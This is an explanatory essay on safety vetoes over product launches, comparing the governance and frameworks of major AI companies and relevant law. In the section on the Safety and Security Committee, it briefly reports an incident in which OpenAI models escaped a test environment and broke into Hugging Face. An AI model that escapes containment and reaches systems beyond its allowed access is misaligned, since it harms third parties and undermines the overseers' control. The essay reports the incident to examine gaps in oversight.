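# Should a Safety Team Be Able to Veto a Product Launch?

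## Who decides on a launch, and what a veto is

A safety veto is a safety team's power to stop a product launch when others in the company want to go ahead. The safety team, which banks call the risk function, is the staff whose job is to assess and limit the harm a product may do. Any company with a risky product, such as aircraft, loans or artificial intelligence, has to decide whether the team should have a veto and what it may consider when using it.

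Some people argue that safety staff are effective only if they can block a launch without considering its value, because anyone who has to weigh revenue against danger will eventually favor revenue. Others argue that a company that ignores the value of its products will lose the money and influence it needs to pursue its mission, including its safety work. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because "veto" and "value" each have several meanings.

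### The path to a launch

In a typical technology company, a product team builds something and asks to release it. The safety team tests it and reports what it found. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release it. The board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, oversees the process and can step in.

Many large companies, especially banks, describe this division of labour with a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The managers who develop a product are responsible for its risks. The risk team supports, monitors and challenges those managers but does not decide. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports directly to the board. Schuett places company lawyers with the risk team if they only give support and have no decision power. A safety team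 with a veto fits the model awkwardly, because it has taken over part of a decision that the model leaves to the product's managers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for AI models that might do severe harm, shows the steps in more detail. Staff test what a new model can do and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the model crosses a set level of dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, the group also gets a report on the safeguards and the risk that remains with them in place. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and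 the board can reverse it.

Companies differ in how much they write down about who decides on a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them on criteria that include a management-level risk committee, a protocol for go/no-go decisions and a named owner for every key risk. One company scored 90% for its committee, 75% for its protocol and 0% for its risk owners.

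A release is also seldom a single decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next one: research in a sealed-off environment, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier choices about which tests to run, or which incidents to class as minor, can make a release inevitable before anyone formally asks for permission. A safety team that first sees a product in the week before launch may have little chance of using its veto well.

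### From advice to a final veto

Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that recommending a stop, requesting a delay and publishing concerns are not the same as having the power to stop something. Several levels of authority lie between these and a veto. They are easiest to tell apart if we suppose that the safety team wants to delay a launch and the chief executive wants to go ahead now.

The weakest form of authority is advice, where the safety team gives its opinion but the product team can launch without asking for it. Under mandatory consultation, the product team must ask for the safety team's opinion and wait for it, but doesn't have to follow it. OpenAI's procedure is between these two. The advisory group reviews every launch that the framework covers, but the company's leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

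A right of escalation lets the safety team take its objection past the product manager to the chief executive or the board, who then decide whether to launch. A right of delay lets the team hold the launch for a fixed time, or until a particular test is finished, without persuading anyone first. The time limit matters because a team that can renew a delay indefinitely effectively has a veto.

A veto is the power to stop a launch that others want, but not to order one. OpenAI's board has a broader power, because it can reverse a decision in either direction. Many vetoes can be overridden by someone more senior, and their strength depends mostly on how hard that is. If the chief executive can do it with a short email, the veto amounts to little more than escalation. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests a harder override, in which a company's directors can overrule its ethics board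 only with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have AI companies publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power to stop, who can override it and which body must be told of the override. They would also put on record the name of anyone who overrides a warning.

If the veto is final, nobody in the company can overrule it. Before a rocket launch, for example, the launch team polls every station, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, whether or not the person who said it could persuade the others. This is hard for a company to arrange. According to *How to design an AI ethics board*, it is very difficult and perhaps impossible to make an internal body's decisions legally binding, and senior management can disband the body. An outside body can sign a contract with the company, but the company can still go ahead and accept liability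 for the breach. So even a final veto depends on rules that somebody usually has the power to change. Its real protection may be informal, such as the prospect that its holders will resign in public or that employees will leave with them.

An approval right means that a launch waits until a named person or body agrees to it, whereas ordinarily it goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. In effect, this is a standing veto. If the safety team is overworked or undecided, its silence blocks the launch instead of allowing it. Google has such a body, the Launch Review forum at its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026).

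Risk reviewers at Meta used to have a similar right. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported that updates to Facebook and Instagram could not reach users until risk assessors approved them. Under the new system, the product team in most cases fills in a questionnaire, an automated system instantly returns a decision with a list of requirements, and the product team confirms that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to seek it. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions. For launches under the new system, however, the human reviewers' right of approval became something closer to an advisory role, without any necessary change in their expertise.

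### What the decider may weigh

Who has the power to decide on a launch is a separate question from what they may consider when deciding. A safety officer with a final veto might have instructions to weigh revenue. A chief executive with sole authority over launches might have to respect a ceiling on risk that nobody in the company can raise. Someone who calls for a safety team that can say no "whatever the cost" is asking for both a power and a restriction on the reasons for using it, though one could want either without the other.

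Most of the proposals use one of a few rules for what the decider may consider. A safety-only rule allows the decider to consider only harm. A mission-only rule allows the decider to consider the organisation's stated public purpose but not investors' profit; OpenAI has bound its directors to a rule of this kind on safety questions. A weighing rule requires the decider to compare expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) with expected benefit.

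Under a limit rule, someone sets a maximum level of risk in advance, and a product's value is considered only if its risk is below that level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual procedure for AI, in which the developer reassesses the risk after adding safeguards and, if the risk is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts the launch or recalls the product. The limit need not be a number. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a person has to judge what is sufficient.

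"Value" is also ambiguous. It can mean profit for investors, revenue that funds the mission (which for an AI company may include its safety research), or benefit to users. Much of the benefit to users never appears in the company's accounts. For example, a patient who gets a correct diagnosis sooner gains far more than the price of the software. Someone can consistently want to keep investors' profit out of a safety decision and think it wrong to ignore the patient. Revenue is harder to classify because the same dollar could go to a shareholder or a safety researcher, and the company may not know which on the day of the launch.

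### A worked example

An invented company has a product ready to launch. Launching now would earn $200m but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $50bn of harm. (This is below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) Another month of testing and repair would cost $15m in lost revenue and cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. The expected harm is $50m if the company launches now and $10m if it waits.

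| How the decider decides | Launch now | Wait a month | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs all the harm | $200m − $50m = $150m | $185m − $10m = $175m | Wait |
| Weighs only the tenth of the harm that the company would pay for | $200m − $5m = $195m | $185m − $1m = $184m | Launch now |
| Applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000, too high | 1 in 5,000, too high | Neither |
| Considers safety only, with no threshold | $50m of expected harm | $10m of expected harm | Never launch |

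The two deciders who weigh risks against benefits use the same method and estimates but reach opposite answers, because they count different people's risks. Waiting averts $40m of expected harm. A company that would pay for only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, saves $4m by waiting and gives up $15m. It would have to bear more than 37.5% of the harm to gain from waiting. An outsider therefore learns very little from a company's statement that "we weigh the risks against the benefits" unless the company also says whose risks it means.

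The limit of 1 in 10,000 blocks both options, so the product has to get safer before anyone may consider money. Suppose a second month of work cut the chance by another factor of five, to 1 in 25,000. The launch would then pass, and it would be worth $200m − $30m − $2m = $168m. If the estimates are right, the limit costs $7m compared with launching after one month. But the estimates may be wrong, and if the true chances were ten times as high as the testers thought, launching after two months would be worth $65m more than launching after one.

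The safety-only decider never launches, because an unreleased product has an expected harm of zero (unless it would have prevented harm elsewhere). Almost everything worth selling carries some risk, so anyone who applies this rule in practice must have some notion of "safe enough", written or unwritten. Once they write it down in advance, they will block the same launches as someone applying a limit rule with the same threshold.

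So far, the calculation counts only revenue as a benefit of launching now. A month's delay also deprives users of the product's value to them beyond its price. When the decider counts all the harm, waiting is ahead by $25m, so the same decider should launch now if users' losses exceed $25m. Someone who follows a mission-only rule and dismisses the $15m of lost revenue as investors' money would accept the delay until users' losses reached $40m. But if that revenue funds the mission, the $15m counts, the threshold falls back to $25m, and the mission-only rule gives the same answer as the weighing rule. How much a mission-only rule constrains a company therefore seems to depend largely on how the company classifies its income.

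### Wrongful release and wrongful block

Whoever decides can commit a wrongful release, by launching a product the company should have stopped, or a wrongful block, by stopping one it should have launched. Whether a decision is wrongful depends on the standard used to judge it. If that standard counts all the harm, the company that pays for a tenth of it commits a wrongful release by launching now, and the decider who considers only safety commits a wrongful block by shelving a product that would be worth $175m after a month's work.

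Results are a poor guide to whether a launch or a veto was right. If the company launches now, nothing bad happens 999 times out of 1,000, and the executive who took the risk looks justified. A product that never launches has no accidents and no customers, so there is almost no evidence about whether blocking it was right. For similar reasons, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. They warn that reviewers who look only at bad outcomes will encourage surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients.

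A veto can block a release but can't release a product that has already been blocked. If everyone's judgement stays the same, adding a veto can therefore only reduce wrongful releases and can only increase wrongful blocks, though people may check less carefully once they know that somebody will check after them. Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In the example, a safety team that delays an immediate launch by a month gains $25m in expected value, while one that kills the product loses the $150m that an immediate launch was worth. The team would need to make six such delays to make up for killing one product.

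## Who can stop a launch at the leading AI companies

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they look for severe risks in a new model and what they will do about any they find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features these frameworks share. Most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, let the chief executive or a few senior colleagues decide whether to stop a launch. But OpenAI has also promised two state attorneys general that a committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release, and that its directors will not consider investors' profit in decisions about safety.

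### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, but its members depend on the leaders they advise for their positions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member who kept objecting to launches could therefore lose their position within a year.

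The group has no veto, but it does have some ways to slow a launch. It decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it can ask for deeper testing before it makes a recommendation. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Much of the company could therefore find out if the chief executive overrode the group, which gives the chief executive some reason not to do it.

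The group considers how capable the model is, how someone could use that capability to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk already comes from other companies' models. Revenue is not on the list, but commercial pressure can influence the group indirectly, because its members must try to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

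The argument for that last provision is that withholding a dangerous capability may not prevent much harm if another company already sells it. But OpenAI would use the provision when a competitor launches, which is also when a delay is likely to hurt OpenAI the most.

The framework gives the chief executive fewer instructions than it gives the group. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Once the chief executive judges the safeguards sufficient, the framework neither requires nor forbids considering revenue. It therefore sets a limit on risk, but the chief executive, who is the person who most wants to launch, decides whether a model meets it.

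### What OpenAI's directors may consider

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit kept control. California's attorney general, who supervises charities there, agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions recorded in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured largely the same conditions.

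Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the new company's charter must require its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same restriction covers members of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee when they act in that role.

This is a mission-only rule, which permits more than a safety-only rule would. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity, so the directors must consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. Suppose a model would help researchers find new drugs but has a small chance of helping someone make a weapon. Under a safety-only rule, the directors could consider only the weapon risk. Under the mission-only rule, they have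 to ask which choice leaves humanity better off, and they might reasonably vote to release the model. They can't, however, count the few billion dollars a delay would cost stockholders as a reason to release it.

The Delaware attorney general seems to have wanted something closer to a safety-only rule. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists ensuring that OpenAI's "public safety mission has primacy" as one of her aims. But the commitment listed in the same announcement is for directors to consider the mission, which the announcement describes as benefiting humanity, with safe development as one part of it. A director would therefore have good grounds for giving weight to benefits such as new drugs.

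The memorandum doesn't settle whether directors may also count revenue that would pay for safety research.

Even so, the clause departs a long way from what company law normally requires. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their loyalty to the company and its stockholders, and may look after other people only if doing so ultimately benefits the stockholders. They can still refuse a dangerous launch, because lawsuits and a ruined reputation hurt stockholders too. Delaware law gives directors of a public benefit corporation more latitude. They must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, and none of these automatically takes priority. Directors who gave profit some weight in a safety decision would be following the statute, but at OpenAI they would be breaching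 the charter.

The memorandum ties the clause to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change the board's usual powers. The ordinary balancing still applies outside safety and security, so a great deal depends on whether a decision counts as a safety decision.

The clause also addresses directors, but the chief executive, who may not be a director, makes the first decision on a launch. Sam Altman is both, and it isn't clear whether he approves a model as chief executive or as a director. It's also unclear whether a delegate outside the board has to ignore profit.

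### The committee that can halt a release

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's document cover OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Paragraph 9 gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This right is based on a contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

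The Preparedness Framework describes a committee that has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, which is weaker than a right to approve launches. Yet the memorandum presents the approval right as a continuation of existing practice. Without seeing the contract, an outsider can't tell whether every launch needs the committee's approval or only the ones it asks to review.

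Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and so owes no duty to the company's stockholders. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive.

A model that fails the risk thresholds should not be released. Even when a model passes them, Paragraph 11 lets the committee require further safeguards or halt the release. This power is useful when a danger emerges that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds, but it also means a product team can meet every written requirement and still be refused. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice.

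The memorandum names nobody who can override the committee. But the nonprofit's board gave the committee its powers and could presumably take them back, since the memorandum requires only that the attorney general be told in advance of any material change. If the company defied the committee, the nonprofit could replace the company's directors, because it alone appoints them and can remove them. California could also take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

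### How much the committee can do in practice

The most detailed public review of these arrangements comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. They aren't neutral, but OpenAI could answer several of their complaints by publishing a document.

They point out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what "safety and security" covers, although both the mission-only rule and the approval right depend on the meaning of that phrase. They don't know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

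The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The important decisions were about how to test an unreleased model, how closely to watch it and when to resume after something went wrong, not whether to launch it. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so decisions like these seem to fall within it, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. A power to halt releases would not have helped if nobody brought the earlier decisions to the committee.

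California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the board's mission-only rule did little to change how employees worked.

Critics also complain that the two boards are nearly the same. As of September 2026, every director except Kolter sat on both. The memorandum requires at least one more nonprofit-only director by late October, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not named one by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

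The overlap may not matter much when everyone agrees that a question is about safety, because directors have to put the mission first on either board. It matters more when they decide whether a question is about safety. If they decide it isn't, stockholders' interests count again, and the same directors have to look after them. The approval right has a similar problem because it is a contract between two organisations with almost the same directors. If the company broke it, the people deciding whether to enforce it would largely be the people who had broken it. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on directors' duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

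The last complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The memorandum does entitle the nonprofit to the company's staff and resources free of charge, which helps, but those staff would be checking their own employer. A committee in this position could still refuse a launch when the company's own testers were worried, but it would have much more trouble finding a danger they had missed or played down.

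### New rules at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has had two rulebooks since May 2026. It wrote the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The new framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI will not deploy a model without more safeguards if the remaining risk is above the level the company judges acceptable. If the risk is lower, OpenAI may deploy the model but must write down why it accepts the risk and what would undermine that justification. The new framework mostly defers to the old one on who makes the decision, though it gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for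 European purposes. The Safety and Security Committee sees material changes to the framework "for oversight" rather than for approval.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, while under the new framework the group's recommendations only inform the company's written justification. The new framework also omits the promise to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until adequate safeguards exist. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under state law, so a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be cheaper to break. OpenAI would presumably answer that the Preparedness Framework exists to go further than the law demands. That is fair, but the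 critics are worried because the law may not hold OpenAI to those further promises.

OpenAI expected to update its older framework, from April 2025, before any model reached Critical capability. That version was still in place in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

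OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An unconvincing argument should be enough to delay the run. However, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the framework to codify them.

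The reviews that OpenAI announced in November apply the same idea each time a model moves to wider use. The Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The word "may" matters because a review that the project's own managers could pass without the advisory group would be much weaker than one that needed its agreement.

### Anthropic

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the final decision on a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of all twelve companies, found no other company with a dedicated executive of this kind, but found it unclear whether the officer was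 there to make decisions or to challenge them. If a launch needed both signatures, the officer had a veto. The policy said only that the two "will make the ultimate determination", not what would happen if they disagreed.

The board approved changes to the policy and received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. So did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The trust received each deployment decision and the reports behind it before the model's release. It had no right under the policy to stop a launch, although directors may think harder about one when the people who appoint them are reading the same reports. Employees could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, and Anthropic promised to create a way to bring complaints about the officer to the board.

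In February 2026, Anthropic issued a third version of the policy that dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. The previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

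### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that review dangerous models. The third version, from September 2025, replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Google has since said that its Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the change may reflect what the company publishes more than how it works. Google DeepMind is unusually frank about what reviewers may consider. It assesses risk "holistically", balances safety with innovation, and can justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. This is close to a rule for weighing these factors, but the company doesn't state its method, so it is hard to say what it would refuse to release.

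Microsoft assigns responsibility for risk to designated senior executives, and was the only company to do so explicitly. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework describes the role's duties only vaguely. The framework is subject to internal audit. In the version published in February 2025, Microsoft asked staff who recommend a deployment to show that the model's marginal benefits outweigh any remaining risk. Executives or their delegates then decide whether to deploy it. The framework doesn't limit those benefits to ones for users or the public.

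At Meta, a specific leadership team is responsible for decisions, and outside experts take part "where relevant". Meta commits to stopping development if safeguards fail, which is firmer language than most of its competitors use. But the commitment applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the threats on Meta's list. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, the commitment would not apply to Meta's model, however much damage it might do.

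xAI's framework became weaker when the company revised it in August 2025, with "may" taking the place of "would" in several commitments. The company says that it may temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It doesn't clearly identify who would make that judgement. It does promise to protect employees who report breaches, including to government agencies when there is an imminent threat to the public.

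OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all, in one form or another, measured risk against what their competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that this lets one company's lapse weaken the standards of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued, conversely, that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with less protection. Both could be right, in which case no company can fix the problem by rewriting its own framework.

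### How the frameworks scored on decision-making

The same study graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Companies did best where they only had to describe how they make launch decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their go/no-go protocols, including six that scored 75%, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, while xAI scored 10%.

The companies scored much worse on independent checks on management. The median score was 0% for both a management risk committee and an executive risk officer. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% for internal audit. OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee, but only 50% for the advisory group's ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had the best risk committee. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer,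 the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is responsible for selling products.

Anthropic scored 49% on risk governance as a whole, the category that includes these criteria, followed by OpenAI at 35%, Microsoft at 25%, xAI at 16%, Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. A company that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap was wider here than in any other part of the study, perhaps because AI companies have not adopted the risk committees and internal audit that banks and airlines developed long ago.

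These grades assess written policies, and a company can publish a good protocol and ignore it. Google DeepMind scored low even though it has a forum that approves every model release. Anthropic's grade is for a policy it has since replaced. Still, employees who want to object to a launch need written rules to cite, and most of these companies have very few that help.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and how internal governance ensures that this happens. The law doesn't specify who must decide or give anyone a veto. A company that wrote "the chief executive decides alone" would probably comply with this part of the law. Fines go up to $1 million per violation,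 which is small compared with the revenue from a major launch, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. Vague frameworks are safer to publish, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers company structure in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They must also define who oversees those risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance that the process works. One way to satisfy the code is to give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who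 run research and products, and monitoring to an executive who runs neither.

This is much like the three lines of defence that banks use. The code protects the independence of whoever monitors the risk and requires that they have adequate resources, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a launch. Neither law requires a company to leave commercial value out of the decision. OpenAI's mission-only rule comes from its history as a charity, and a competitor founded as an ordinary company has no comparable obligation.

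Anthropic's entry in the table describes the policy before its third version. "Not stated" means that the framework does not identify anyone, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Company | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What they may weigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision either way | Chief executive: whether safeguards sufficiently minimize severe harm. Directors: the mission only |
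| Anthropic | Internal teams, through reports on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports | Whether safeguards keep risk acceptable, with some allowance for competitors' conduct |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | An "appropriate governance function"; Google says its Launch Review forum approves releases | Not stated | Safety balanced with innovation, and risk compared with competitors' models |
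| Microsoft | Staff who evaluate the model | Designated senior executives or delegates | Not stated | Whether marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Meta | Staff from several disciplines, with outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Not stated | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Whether risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

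## The case for safety authority that ignores commercial value

At most of the leading AI companies, the executives who are responsible for revenue also decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Many safety specialists think this is a mistake. They think the people who judge the danger need real power over the launch and should ignore its commercial value when making that judgement.

The idea comes from older industries. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, introduced the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". It also says that a nuclear plant's operator should tell all staff that safety overrides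 production and project schedules "if necessary". The IAEA still uses this definition but now applies it to protection and safety in general.

This is weaker than the phrase "overriding priority" suggests. Each issue gets the attention its significance warrants, so a trivial fault needn't shut down a reactor. The IAEA also wanted large operators to have independent units that scrutinise safety and report to senior management, but it left authority over the plant with the plant manager. Its advisers expected operators to answer "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions for operators to ask themselves.

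In AI, the best-known complaint comes from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI and resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities for "quite some time", Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike was asking for resources and attention rather than a veto, but a safety team without the resources to test a model won't know when to block it.

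Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, replied that they would accept later releases if models took longer to reach the company's safety bar. OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for this reason in September 2026, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Critics still object that the company's leaders set that bar and decide whether a model has met it. Their five main arguments for changing this support different kinds of authority.

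### Revenue is easier to measure than harm

A company can estimate the revenue from a launch fairly well and will see the first of it within weeks. Serious harm is more distant, and experts disagree about how likely it is. When people weigh a reliable estimate against a disputed one, they tend to discount the disputed one, particularly if their colleagues are waiting to launch. If this is right, a reviewer who weighs revenue against harm will underrate the harm, even without meaning to.

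Even modestly underrating a risk can change a decision. The invented company in the worked example should wait a month, because the delay costs $15m in revenue and averts $40m of expected harm. But the $40m depends on an estimate of how likely an accident is. If a reviewer decides the estimate is three times too high, waiting appears to avert only about $13m, and the reviewer approves the launch. The $15m comes from a sales forecast, which anyone is unlikely to cut by as much.

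Deadlines can have the same effect as revenue. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the screensaver reinforced the message that the deadline came first, whatever managers said about safety. Leveson and colleagues also modelled NASA's later plans to return to the Moon. In the model, trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because it caused so much rework. This surprised the managers, who had apparently overestimated the benefits of hurrying and underestimated the risks.

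Inc. Russia, summarising a November 2026 Axios investigation, reported that some researchers at AI companies worry that commercial interests and competition could similarly affect release decisions. Their worries are not evidence of how reviewers actually behave.

The premise that reviewers underrate harm is open to challenge, because people also exaggerate vivid dangers, and an AI that escapes human control is a very vivid one. Even if the premise is true, a company could tell reviewers to double their estimates of harm instead of telling them to ignore revenue. Supporters can reply that nobody knows whether doubling is enough, and that the people who want to launch would argue about the multiplier too.

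### Other people already speak for value

Even an unbiased safety team might do better to ignore revenue, because the product, sales and finance teams already tell the chief executive what a delay would cost. If the safety team also factors in that cost before giving its advice, the chief executive will count it twice.

Suppose waiting would avert $40m of expected harm but cost $25m in revenue, so the company should wait. The safety team subtracts the $25m itself and reports that waiting is worth $15m. The chief executive mistakes this for an estimate of the harm, compares it with the $25m, and launches, so the lost revenue is counted twice. Economists have formally modelled a similar idea, that an organisation can learn more from opposed advocates than from a neutral adviser.

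The argument for ignoring commercial value works only if someone else weighs that value against the harm. When the safety team gives advice, the chief executive can weigh the harm against the revenue and count each once. When the team has a final veto, nobody weighs the two. The product team may propose a launch because of the revenue, but the safety team decides whether it happens based on the harm alone. The argument is therefore a good reason for safety advice to ignore commercial value, but a much weaker reason for a final veto to ignore it.

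The safety team also needs a budget that the product's managers don't control. At NASA, project managers "purchased" safety work from another department, so a manager who wanted less scrutiny could buy less of it. This is one reason Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that safety engineers should be independent of project management.

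### Outsiders bear most of the harm

A company's accounts include all its revenue from a launch but little of the damage to people who never bought the product. These people haven't agreed to the risk, and it is wrong to expose others to serious danger for profit without their consent, so the company's profit shouldn't count as a reason for exposing them.

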